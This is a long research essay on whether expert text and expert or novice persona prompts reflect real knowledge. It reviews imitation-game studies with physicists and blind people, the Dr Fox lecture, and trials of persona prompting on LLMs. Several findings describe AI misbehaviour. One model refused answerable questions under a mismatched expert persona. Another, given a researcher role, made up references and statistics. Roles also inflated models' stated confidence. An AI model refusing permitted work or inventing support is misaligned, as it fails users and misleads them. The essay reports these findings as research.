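Perception leaves much less of a trace in what experts write. Brams et al. (2019) list three proposed features of experts' eye movements: efficient search, selective attention and a wider visual span. A radiologist's report records what she found but none of these features. Chase and Simon thought that chess players process the board too quickly to describe how they do it. They also described how practice turns slow, conscious reasoning into fast, unconscious perception, so the expert is no longer aware of the steps by the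 time she writes. Training a model on expert text could therefore teach it to skip steps without giving it the perception that lets an expert skip them safely.

Some of this hidden knowledge can still be written down. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers interviewed them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later team used the cues to create a training programme for new nurses. A model trained on everything nurses had written before those interviews could have learned to sound like an experienced nurse and still missed the cues that experienced nurses were using.

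## Can people tell who is an expert from words alone?

Experts leave much of what they know unwritten, so it is unclear how well anyone could recognise an expert by reading. Researchers have tested human judges on this in several experiments. The results are relevant to the recognition claim because a language model also has only words to judge from.

### A sociologist among physicists

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, began interviewing physicists who search for gravitational waves (ripples in space and time) in 1972. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade travelling to nearly all their conferences. He learned to discuss their physics over lunch, though he couldn't do a calculation or help build a detector. He called this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. People who can do the work have contributory expertise.

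Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the idea to a dispute about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was severely disabled from birth but fluent in conversation. Collins and Evans conclude that a community needs both practice and language to form its understanding of the world, but that one person can acquire this understanding through talk alone. They propose that such a person could, in principle, match a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They call this a bold conjecture and accept that it may be wrong.

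Researchers test this with imitation games, in which judges try to tell a real member of a group from a pretender by their answers to questions. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes his own attempt to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. One physicist in the field set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist answered them. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

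The rules favoured him, since they excluded mathematics and personal questions. The organisers also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. This made the game easier to pass but also a better test of content, because the judges could rely less on how the answers were worded.

In 2015 Collins ran a larger version with eight new questions, including what noise a detector avoids by being underground and very cold, and whether a single detector could locate the source of a continuous signal. Nine people answered, and markers scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), for a maximum total of 32. The table shows the average totals, with the markers across the top.

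| Who answered | Four gravitational-wave physicists | Two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | Two other social scientists | Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

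The physicists placed Collins just below their colleagues and well above the astronomers. The astronomers were scientists too, and the best of them had picked up the subject from seminars and from reviewing papers, so sounding like a scientist was not enough for a high mark. The two social scientists with no background in the subject gave everyone between 17 and 20 points and couldn't tell the physicists from Collins or from other sociologists.

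Later, two physicists from unrelated specialties marked the same answers. One gave nearly random marks. The other gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. No other marker separated Collins so clearly from the real experts, and he suspects that style played a part. If he is right, an outsider identified the practitioners partly by how they wrote and underrated Collins, whose answers the specialists thought were nearly as good. With so few markers, the result could also be luck.

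### Colour, pitch and crossing the road

If Collins passed because of long immersion, other people who have had it should pass too, and people who haven't should fail. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, and in an interview quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), Collins reports that judges couldn't tell them from people with normal colour vision. Few people spend much time among those with perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing a reference note, so on this theory someone pretending to have it should be easy to catch.

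Imitation games with blind and sighted people test how well each group can pass as the other. Collins found that blind people were much better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. Arsal, Suss and colleagues repeated the comparison with tighter controls in *The Modified Imitation Game* (2021). Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read or listened to the accounts one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The table gives the judges' sensitivity, which is zero for guessing. For a judge with no bias towards either answer, a sensitivity of 0.94 corresponds to about 68% correct and 0.44 to about 59%.

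| Judges | Real or pretended blindness | Real or pretended sight |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Blind judges did best on accounts of blindness, and ordinary sighted judges did best on accounts of sight. Length may have helped to expose the pretenders, since genuine accounts by blind people averaged 338 words and the imitations 184. But it doesn't easily explain why blind judges did better than sighted ones, because all the judges had the same accounts. The blind judges may have noticed details such as which way the cars were going. One blind participant wanted the cars in the nearest lane to be going straight, because they provide a shield from cars turning left, while a sighted pretender talked mostly about beeping signals.

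The results also count against the strong version of Collins and Evans's conjecture. Sighted judges identified blind people pretending to be sighted more often than chance, even though the blind people had spent their lives among sighted people. Arsal and colleagues had predicted that the judges would do no better than chance. Length was little help to the judges, since genuine accounts averaged 85 words and pretended ones 77.

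### Did Collins know physics or only sound as if he did?

*Spot the physicist*, a review in Physics World, objects that one mathematical question would have exposed Collins. Collins and Evans reply that physicists don't use mathematics when they referee papers or sit on committees, and that many hardly need it. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work. The review also argues that a physicist from another field would referee a paper better than a sociologist who had passed the imitation game, because doing physics teaches skills that conversation doesn't. The 2015 marks partly answer this argument, since the astronomers did much worse than Collins on the questions and one of the two outside physicists marked almost at random. But refereeing a paper may involve checking a calculation, which Collins could not do.

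An argument Collins had in 2000 is better evidence that he understood the subject. Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, told him that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the low noise the project needed, so the 4-kilometre detectors would gain the rest of their sensitivity from their length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the light in the instrument that the large detectors would need, and it had not. He then asked whether adding it could bring new noise. Barish agreed that it could, but considered such noise a technical nuisance, not a fundamental problem. Collins was drawing on the arguments of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, but he still had to see which question would weaken Barish's case, and knowing the vocabulary would not have been enough for that.

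One of Collins's mistakes in 2015 also suggests that he had learned more than a manner of speaking. He thought that detectors should go underground mainly to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air, and he marked the physicists wrong for disagreeing. His answer had been correct a decade earlier, when he was closer to the field, but physicists had since found that ripples in the ground matter more. Someone who had learned only how physicists talk would have had no specific belief to go out of date. A language model trained on text up to a certain date can make the same kind of mistake.

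Blind people's understanding of colour is further evidence that people can gain real knowledge from talk. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports a study by Judy Kim and colleagues of 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. The blind participants had developed a rich understanding of colour through language alone, and it went well beyond facts such as that bananas are yellow.

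Interactional expertise therefore seems to be real knowledge, but only part of what a physicist has. Collins's answers were mostly right, as the truth claim requires, but he could not build a gravitational-wave detector, which is the kind of ability the capability claim concerns. A perfect reader of his answers could have learned that he understood how gravitational waves are detected without learning whether he could build a detector.

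### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly tested whether a sufficiently impressive lecturer could make experienced listeners feel they had learned something from a lecture with no meaningful content (hypothesis quoted in Knight, 1977, *The Dr. Fox Effect*). They gave a professional actor the name Dr Fox and an invented biography, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". According to Armstrong (1980), he talked for an hour in double talk, false logic and contradictions, with another half hour for discussion. The 55 listeners, across three occasions, included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They rated the lecture clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

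The experiment shows less than its reputation suggests. Naftulin and his colleagues didn't include a genuine lecture for comparison, so we don't know how much better a real game theorist would have done. The listeners knew medicine and education but not game theory, so they were judging from outside the field, like the two social scientists who gave everyone roughly the same total for their answers about gravitational waves. They also had more than words to judge by, since the actor looked distinguished and his biography presented him as an expert.

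A later experiment varied delivery and content separately. According to the abstract, reprinted by Discover, 207 students rated a lecture and then took a 26-item test on it. Students learned more when the lecture had more content and when the delivery was more "seductive". Their ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull, so with a lively lecturer the ratings did not show a difference that the test could detect.

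Peer and Babad replicated the original study with the original video in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*. According to the title, they ruled out "educational seduction", which contradicts the usual interpretation that the audience believed it had learned something important. People can enjoy a talk and find it clear without believing they learned from it, so the 1973 ratings were never strong evidence for that interpretation. The finding that none of the listeners noticed the nonsense is harder to dismiss.

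### Long words

Readers of written medical advice can't see or hear the person giving it. In *Tell-Tale Words* (Toma and D'Angelo, 2015), readers without medical expertise judged how expert the writers of online medical advice were. Of the cues that affected their judgments, only long words helped them tell doctors' messages from laypeople's.

Use of long words is also correlated with knowledge among students. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) cites a study by Pennebaker and King in which students who used a higher percentage of long words in class assignments got better exam grades. This was true even of multiple-choice exams, where writing style can't affect the grade.

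Of 110 Stanford undergraduates Oppenheimer surveyed, 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He tested whether this works by changing the words of a text but not its content. In his first experiment, he replaced every noun, verb and adjective in six graduate school applications with the longest suitable entry in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), readers gave the originals an average of 0.67 and the fully reworded versions −2.1. Versions with only every third word replaced averaged −0.17.

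The thesaurus may have produced bad writing, so Oppenheimer also did the reverse, replacing the long words in a sociology abstract with short ones. Readers rated the author's intelligence 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original. In another experiment, readers saw one of two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, and half of them learned that he had written it.

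| | Simpler translation | More complex translation |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Readers judged the same ideas in all four cases, but the simpler translation raised their rating of the author's intelligence by about 0.8, and Descartes's name raised it by 1.7.

Oppenheimer's explanation is that people take text that is hard to read as a sign of a less intelligent author. A hard-to-read font lowered the rating of the author's intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04. When low toner made the text faint, readers could see why it was hard to read and overcorrected, rating the author 5.0 instead of 4.0.

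The evidence in each experiment is weak. The paper reports the main effects in the application and Descartes experiments as significant at the 5% level, but its test statistics correspond to p-values of about 9% and 6%. The effects are all in the same direction, however. Oppenheimer's readers were all Stanford undergraduates, and he notes that experts might find jargon easy to read and take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

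Readers also dislike technical wording on patients' advice forums. In *Believing in Expertise*, Thon and Jucks (2017) varied an author's credentials and language separately for 127 readers. Readers found health information more credible when the author had medical credentials, but less credible when the language was technical. *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* reports another experiment, in which readers accepted an online health article more when it used hedges such as "is presumably similar". A beginner may hedge because he is guessing, but a scientist may also hedge because she knows how weak the evidence is, so hedging is a poor sign of a novice.

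### What a model could learn from these cues

The studies of long words disagree less than they seem to. Pennebaker and King, like Toma and D'Angelo, looked at words that writers had chosen themselves. A doctor writes "myocardial infarction" partly because she knows what it is, so the term carries some information about her. Oppenheimer inserted the long words himself, so they didn't depend on what the writer knew.

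Training a model to raise its own expert–novice ratio could break the same connection, even if the ratio is good enough for recognising experts. A model that has read text by many doctors and patients could learn, correctly, that doctors use more long words, so long words would raise the ratio. This would help it recognise authors who are writing naturally. But a model trained to raise its own ratio can add long words without having the knowledge, as the Stanford students did with a thesaurus.

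Specific cues are harder to fake, such as what Collins asked about power recycling or how a blind pedestrian uses the nearest lane of traffic. In these experiments, judges who knew the subject were usually better at recognising them. A language model may have an advantage over the social scientists who gave everyone similar marks, because it has read a great deal of physics. But it has not taken part in physicists' conversations, which is where Collins and Evans insist people acquire interactional expertise.

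A 1996 paper by Joseph Weber shows what such conversations can add. Weber was a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, but his claims to have detected the waves had lost credibility. In the paper, he reported a link between his old signals and bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists what they thought of it and found that he was the only one who had read it. Collins writes that the paper looks to an outsider like a potential Nobel-winning contribution, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of a large physics preprint server. A newer language model's training data may include Collins's books, which describe the episode, but scientists ignore many other papers without anyone writing down why.

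The answers from the 2015 game would make a good test of the ratio. A researcher could compute the log-ratio of each of the 72 answers, using a prompt for an expert in gravitational-wave physics and one for a novice, and compare the results with the physicists' marks. If the ratio reflects knowledge of the field, Collins should score close to the gravitational-wave physicists and well above the astronomers. If it mostly reflects the way scientists write, the astronomers should score close to the physicists, and Collins may well score below both.

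## Do expert prompts make a model more accurate?

The expert–novice ratio compares two prompted versions of a model, but researchers can also compare each version with the same model when it has no persona. If P(x) is the probability of a text without a persona, the log-ratio splits into two parts:

log [P(x | E) / P(x | N)] = log [P(x | E) / P(x)] + log [P(x) / P(x | N)]

The first term on the right is the expert half of the ratio, and the second is the novice half. For a correct answer, the expert half is positive only if the expert prompt makes that answer more likely than it is without the prompt. Trials that measure accuracy with and without personas therefore show roughly how much each half favours correct answers.

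### The Wharton trial

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI recommend role prompts, such as "You are a world-class Python developer", in their developer guides. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested whether such prompts improve the factual accuracy of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The study used all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get 65% right, while skilled non-experts with unlimited web access get 34%. The study also used 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

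The expert prompts described the model as a world-class expert in one of eight fields. Three low-knowledge prompts described a layperson with no training in the subject, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered each question 25 times per prompt at temperature 1, a setting at which a model picks words in proportion to its own probabilities. The share of correct answers therefore estimates the probability of a correct answer under each prompt, which the ratio depends on.

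On GPQA, no expert prompt significantly improved any model. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models didn't improve significantly with any expert prompt, and accuracy fell significantly in nine comparisons. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better with all five expert prompts. The engineering expert prompt raised its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). That gain probably didn't come from specialist knowledge of engineering, because the test also contained law and chemistry questions, and prompts for experts in several fields helped.

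The low-knowledge prompts (layperson, young child and toddler) did more harm. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA, and the toddler prompt also lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and layperson prompts lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy. But the young child prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's GPQA accuracy by 9.8 points, the only significant gain on that test. Basil and colleagues call this gain a quirk of the model. It could also be luck. Eleven personas and six models allow up to 66 comparisons, and if 66 comparisons were independent, at least one would reach the gain's p-value of 0.005 by chance about a quarter of the time.

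Matching the expert to the question did not help either. On GPQA, a physics expert persona did no better on physics questions than no persona. A persona from the wrong field can act like a novice prompt, and some did much worse than no persona. This happened because Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. The model could attempt the same questions without the persona, so the refusals came from the prompt rather than from a lack of knowledge.

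The trial can't rule out small gains. Basil and colleagues give two confidence intervals for significant gains, each extending about six points either side of the estimate, so a true gain of two or three points could easily have gone undetected in any one model.

### Larger trials find small effects

Zheng, Pei and colleagues had already tested far more roles in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023, final version 2024). They gave 2,410 MMLU questions to open models from four families, using 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. None of the roles did significantly better than no role.

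Models were 0.4 percentage points more accurate with roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, than with roles that didn't. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to four more correct answers in a thousand. It may not come from expertise, since the word "lawyer" also indicates that the topic is law. "You are talking to a lawyer" did slightly better than "You are a lawyer", but we would expect the opposite if the role gave the model a lawyer's knowledge.

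Choosing the best of 162 roles for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy significantly, but with that many attempts, one will often be right by luck. When Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to choose a role in advance, most of their methods barely beat a random choice, and on the Qwen model they did worse. If particular roles reliably brought out particular knowledge, the best role should have been easier to predict.

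In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) proposed three requirements for personas: a model given the persona of an expert in the subject should do at least as well as it does without a persona, irrelevant details such as a name should make no difference, and relevant details such as education should change accuracy in the expected direction. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in total.

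Most expert prompts met the first standard. Depending on the model and the type of expert, accuracy rose or did not change significantly on 78 to 100% of the tasks. The best result was for Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on 37% of tasks when the prompt named a moderately specific field, such as ancient history. When the prompt named a very narrow specialist, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

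Gemma-2-27B wrote these specific personas, for itself and the other eight models, after reading each question. A prompt that begins "You are an expert in properties of the ceiling function" reveals which piece of mathematics the question needs, so the gain may come from the hint rather than the persona. Testing a prompt that names the same topic without mentioning an expert would separate the two effects. The same control would be useful for Erasure of Language Memory, whose expert prefix also lists keywords for its subject.

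The models did badly on the second standard. Names and favourite colours significantly changed accuracy on 14 to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and lowered it by almost 30 points in the worst case. The measure uses the worst result among twelve names or six colours, so some of these drops would occur by chance, but names and colours also lowered scores on average. An expert–novice ratio computed from a single pair of prompts could contain similar noise, which averaging over many wordings of each prompt would reduce.

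On the third standard, accuracy rose by 0.7 points for each step in education, 0.8 for each step in specialisation and 0.2 for each step closer to the subject of the question. Closeness had three levels, so an expert persona in the right field was two steps above one in an unrelated field and scored about 0.4 points higher, as in the trial by Zheng and colleagues. Going from "uneducated" to a graduate education takes five steps, or about 3.5 points if the steps are equal, although the graduate persona itself did not fit the pattern. A real graduate would outscore a person without any schooling by far more on these tests.

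### Newer models and repeated prompts

Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, tested whether the effect depends on model size, using MMLU and MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without a role and with an English prompt to answer as an expert in the subject.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 → 75.4 | 75.6 → 75.4 |
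| Qwen3-8B | 78.2 → 78.2 | 76.4 → 76.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2 → 82.4 | 79.8 → 81.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1 → 85.6 | 83.4 → 85.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1 → 61.8 | 53.9 → 52.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 → 58.9 | 45.8 → 46.7 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the expert prompt did not help the smallest model and added between one and two points to the largest model's score. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a role helps only when the model correctly understands the role and the knowledge that goes with it. To test this, they gave Qwen3-4B fuller descriptions of the expert in subjects where the expert prompt had lowered its score. Most scores moved back towards the original model's. But they had chosen these subjects because the scores had dropped, and scores chosen this way tend to improve with almost any change of prompt.

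Another of their experiments suggests that the gains may come from something other than the expert role. Repeating the same expert prompt several times raised Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Redux to 81.9% in the best language, compared with 77.4% for the best single prompt. Repetition adds no information about the expert, but it helped more than the role did in any of the models. A fair test of the role would compare the repeated expert prompt with a neutral instruction repeated the same number of times.

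### Style, depth and confidence

Expert prompts change a model's writing more consistently than they change its accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields, including medicine, law and finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded each answer from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced it.

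| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| Short expert prompt | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Detailed role chosen for the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

Answers with the detailed roles were longer and often contained more specialist terms and caveats. The jargon is unsurprising, because Xiao and colleagues wrote those roles to encourage professional terminology. The short prompt (e.g. "You are an expert economist") contains no such encouragement, but it also made answers seem deeper and less clear. The detailed roles did slightly better than no role when users wanted advice, and worse when they wanted a concept explained.

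*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares requests from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role with versions of the same requests without the role. Both versions were given the same checkable constraints, such as a ban on commas or a fixed number of sentences. The table shows how the role changed the results for six of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

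| Model | Constraints followed | Expert depth | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.5 | +19.8 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 |

A program checked the constraints, so the first column does not depend on anyone's judgment. All eight models followed fewer constraints when given a role, and answer length did not explain the drop. In one case, a model in the role of an "analyst" had to write a search pattern without using commas anywhere in the response. It kept commas out of the pattern but used them in the explanation it added.

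Qwen3.5-397B graded the answers for depth and correctness. Answers given with an expert role scored higher on depth, partly because they were longer. Among the Qwen models, the gain in depth was 0.97 on a five-point scale overall but only 0.46 between answers of similar length. The gain in correctness is less certain because it depended on the judge. When four models graded the same 200 pairs, Qwen and Gemini rated the answers with a role slightly more correct, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated them slightly less correct. All four rated those answers higher on depth, although Claude Opus did so by a very small margin.

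Some of the depth is real content. One user asked for a method and code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. When the request included "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that the aggressive fluid treatment usual in sepsis can be dangerous for patients with brain injuries, because their brains may swell. Without the role, the answer described a generic prediction method. The role added no medical facts to the prompt, so the model must already have had this knowledge and left it out. An expert prompt may therefore affect which facts a model includes, which multiple-choice tests would not detect.

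But a model can also get a higher depth score by inventing details. Without a role, one model refused to write a medical case study that referred to nonexistent images. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the study and later added unsupported references, and its depth score rose from 1 to 5. Ji and colleagues found that unsupported statistics and named people or institutions made up more than half of such failures when the largest Qwen model answered with a role.

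Playing a persona can also change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had three models estimate how many of ten science questions they could answer correctly, then answer the questions separately. The models gave higher estimates when they played an expert and lower ones when they played a layman, but their accuracy stayed about the same. A ratio computed on statements of confidence would therefore distinguish the two personas even where the ratio computed on the answers did not.

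Even a large gain in accuracy may not come from knowledge. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested five medical models on whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department. Emergency physician and nurse personas raised accuracy by about 20 points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on primary-care cases. The same pattern would appear if the personas only made the models more likely to answer "emergency." Abdullahi and colleagues describe personas as shifting a model's prior expectations, not as guaranteeing expertise.

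### Do tuned models already answer as experts?

Developers tune chat models to give correct and helpful answers, so these models may already answer as well as they can without a persona. If so, an expert prompt can't make them more accurate, which would explain the null results. Luz de Araujo and colleagues think models should behave this way, since users shouldn't have to ask for a competent answer.

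Test difficulty alone does not create such a ceiling. Most models in the table from Zhuang and colleagues had plenty of room to improve, but the prompt could still fail to bring out anything new, and the model's default persona could be the reason. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared activations for the default assistant with those for many other roles, and found that the default assistant resembled a generalist, a consultant or an analyst much more than a hermit, a ghost or a whale. The Wharton baseline wasn't neutral either, because it used a standard GPQA system prompt that begins "You are a very intelligent assistant". The trial therefore compared an expert prompt with a fairly similar one.

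A ceiling would also explain why novice prompts often hurt accuracy while expert prompts rarely help. But if better models were closer to the ceiling, expert prompts should help them less, and in the Qwen3 family they helped the largest model most. Nor does a ceiling explain why expert prompts sometimes lower accuracy, as Hu and colleagues also found on MMLU. It is more likely that the extra instruction distracts the model.

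Testing a model before and after chat tuning would help settle this. The untuned version continues text by all kinds of writers, so by default it writes more like an average author than a consultant. If expert prompts helped only the untuned version, the ceiling would be the better explanation. None of these trials made that comparison.

### What the asymmetry means for the ratio

For a tuned model, the ceiling makes little practical difference. Whether the expert prompt contains no knowledge or only knowledge that the model already uses, P(x | E) is close to P(x) for correct answers, so the expert half of the log ratio is close to zero. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.60 without a persona, 0.60 as an expert and 0.50 as a novice. The expert half is then zero, and the whole preference for the right answer comes from the novice half, which is log(0.60/0.50), or about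 0.18.

Expert prompts make answers longer, more technical and less clear, so style affects the expert half. Over a long answer, even small effects per token would add up to more than the 0.18 from the answer's content. Training a model to raise the ratio would therefore push it towards an expert's style and away from a novice's mistakes, which a tuned model mostly avoids already.

Dropping the expert prompt might make the ratio track knowledge better. In Erasure of Language Memory, this would mean multiplying the model's original probabilities by [P(w | N) / P(w)]^η, which is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a novice prompt and η in place of γ. If this erased a subject as well as the published version does, the expert prefix would be unnecessary. If it erased less, the prefix must contribute something that accuracy tests don't detect, such as a clearer signal of the topic.

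Novice prompts have weaknesses too. The layperson prompt, the closest in the Wharton trial to an ordinary novice, did not reliably lower accuracy in every model, and the layman persona in the experiments by Xu and colleagues hardly changed it. Basil and colleagues report that accuracy fell further when the prompt implied greater ignorance. A toddler prompt may therefore produce a larger difference in accuracy than a layperson prompt, but it also introduces a larger difference in style, since few adult beginners write like four-year-olds. Lower accuracy also doesn't show that the model makes a real beginner's mistakes.

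## Does a model told to be a novice err like one?

Methods that use the expert–novice ratio assume that a model prompted to be a novice answers like a person who lacks the knowledge. A lower test score is weak evidence for this, because the model may miss different questions than a beginner would. Researchers who build simulated students have compared them with real ones, since a trainee teacher learns little from practising on a pupil who already knows the answers. They have mostly found that the simulated students resemble real ones poorly.

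### Fifth-graders who rarely make mistakes

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 had taken at school. The pupils chose from 156 texts and each answered about 30 multiple-choice, true-or-false or checkbox questions, giving nearly 72,000 answers. Six models then answered the same questions. The prompt asked for the answers of a typical 10- to 11-year-old and added that the student "may not always answer correctly".

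Balog and Bakken split the school classes into two halves and used one half as the standard. Those pupils got 68.7% of their answers right. GPT-5.4, playing a fifth-grader, got 97.4% right, and the least accurate of the six models got 95.6%.

Average accuracy ignores how much pupils differ from one another, so the study also compared the whole distribution of scores, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of real pupils' scores, Q that of simulated pupils' scores and M the average of the two, the divergence is

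JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The distance between two score distributions is zero when they are identical and grows as they overlap less. The two halves of the real pupils were 0.006 apart, while GPT-5.4 was 0.732 from the standard. Random guessing came closer than any of the models, at 0.518, because guessers' scores vary more than the models' do.

To make the simulation more realistic, Balog and Bakken limited what the model could use. The model first reads the text and writes down a few facts from it. A second prompt then asks the question without the text, so the model has to answer from those facts. In one version the model keeps four facts for all the questions on a text, and in the other it looks for two facts for each question. The table shows results for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. The last column is the correlation between the shares of simulated and real pupils who got each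 question right.

| Who answered | Gap in average accuracy | Divergence of scores | Correlation on question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the other classes | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 0.309 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Fifth-grader prompt | 0.285 | 0.713 | 0.290 |
| Prompt to get only 65–70% right | 0.073 | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Right answers changed to wrong at random | 0.001 | 0.093 | 0.266 |
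| Four facts per text | 0.031 | 0.086 | 0.304 |
| Two facts per question | 0.238 | 0.470 | 0.454 |

Keeping four facts brought the scores close to the pupils', but so did spoiling right answers at random, so a small divergence is little evidence that the mistakes are realistic. On question difficulty, the four-fact version did worse than guessing. Guessing probably does well here because checkbox questions, which count as right only if every box is right, are hard for guessers and children alike. The two-fact version had the best correlation with difficulty, but it was still far too accurate. Neither version matched both how many mistakes the pupils made and which questions they got wrong.

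Removing information was still more reliable than asking for mistakes. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get only two thirds right had almost no effect, and its gap stayed at 0.277. Limiting it to four facts per text reduced the gap to 0.037. Whether the model kept the facts it considered most important or a random selection from a longer list made little difference.

Reading comprehension is a skill, though, while a novice in virology mostly lacks facts. Leaving out a fact might be easier for a model than reading badly.

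### Characters who reveal what they cannot know

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether models can hold back facts. In one scene, a model plays a game character who speaks no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. The model's input includes the Spanish sentence and a record of the languages the character speaks. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character mentions a mirror in the warehouse.

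A model could also name the right place by luck, so each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang took the rate at which replies named their own scene's fact and subtracted the rate at which they named the twin's fact, so lucky guesses cancel out on average. Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points when the character could not understand the speech and 72 points when the character could not hear it.

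When asked outside the role whether the character understood the speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. The leak was still 68 points in the scenes where they answered correctly. Asking the model to write the line as the scene's author, instead of playing the character, reduced the leak by only 6 points.

Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. These models still passed on what the character was allowed to know about 99% of the time, so their low leaks didn't come from withholding everything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked at 26 points when the record listed only the character's languages, and at 3 points with more reasoning effort. Strong models can therefore keep to a character's limits, but a change in input format can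 make them leak. Changing the system prompt, character description, scene layout and question together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak from 0 to 21 points. In the open-weight Gemma-4-31B, changing the layout alone raised the leak from 0 to 62 points.

The only complete remedy was to give the model just what the character could perceive, which cut the average leak in a second set of scenes from 61 points to zero. Balog and Bakken's method works similarly. Neither remedy is available for expertise, because a model's knowledge of virology is in its weights, and a developer can't remove it by editing the prompt, as they could a Spanish sentence.

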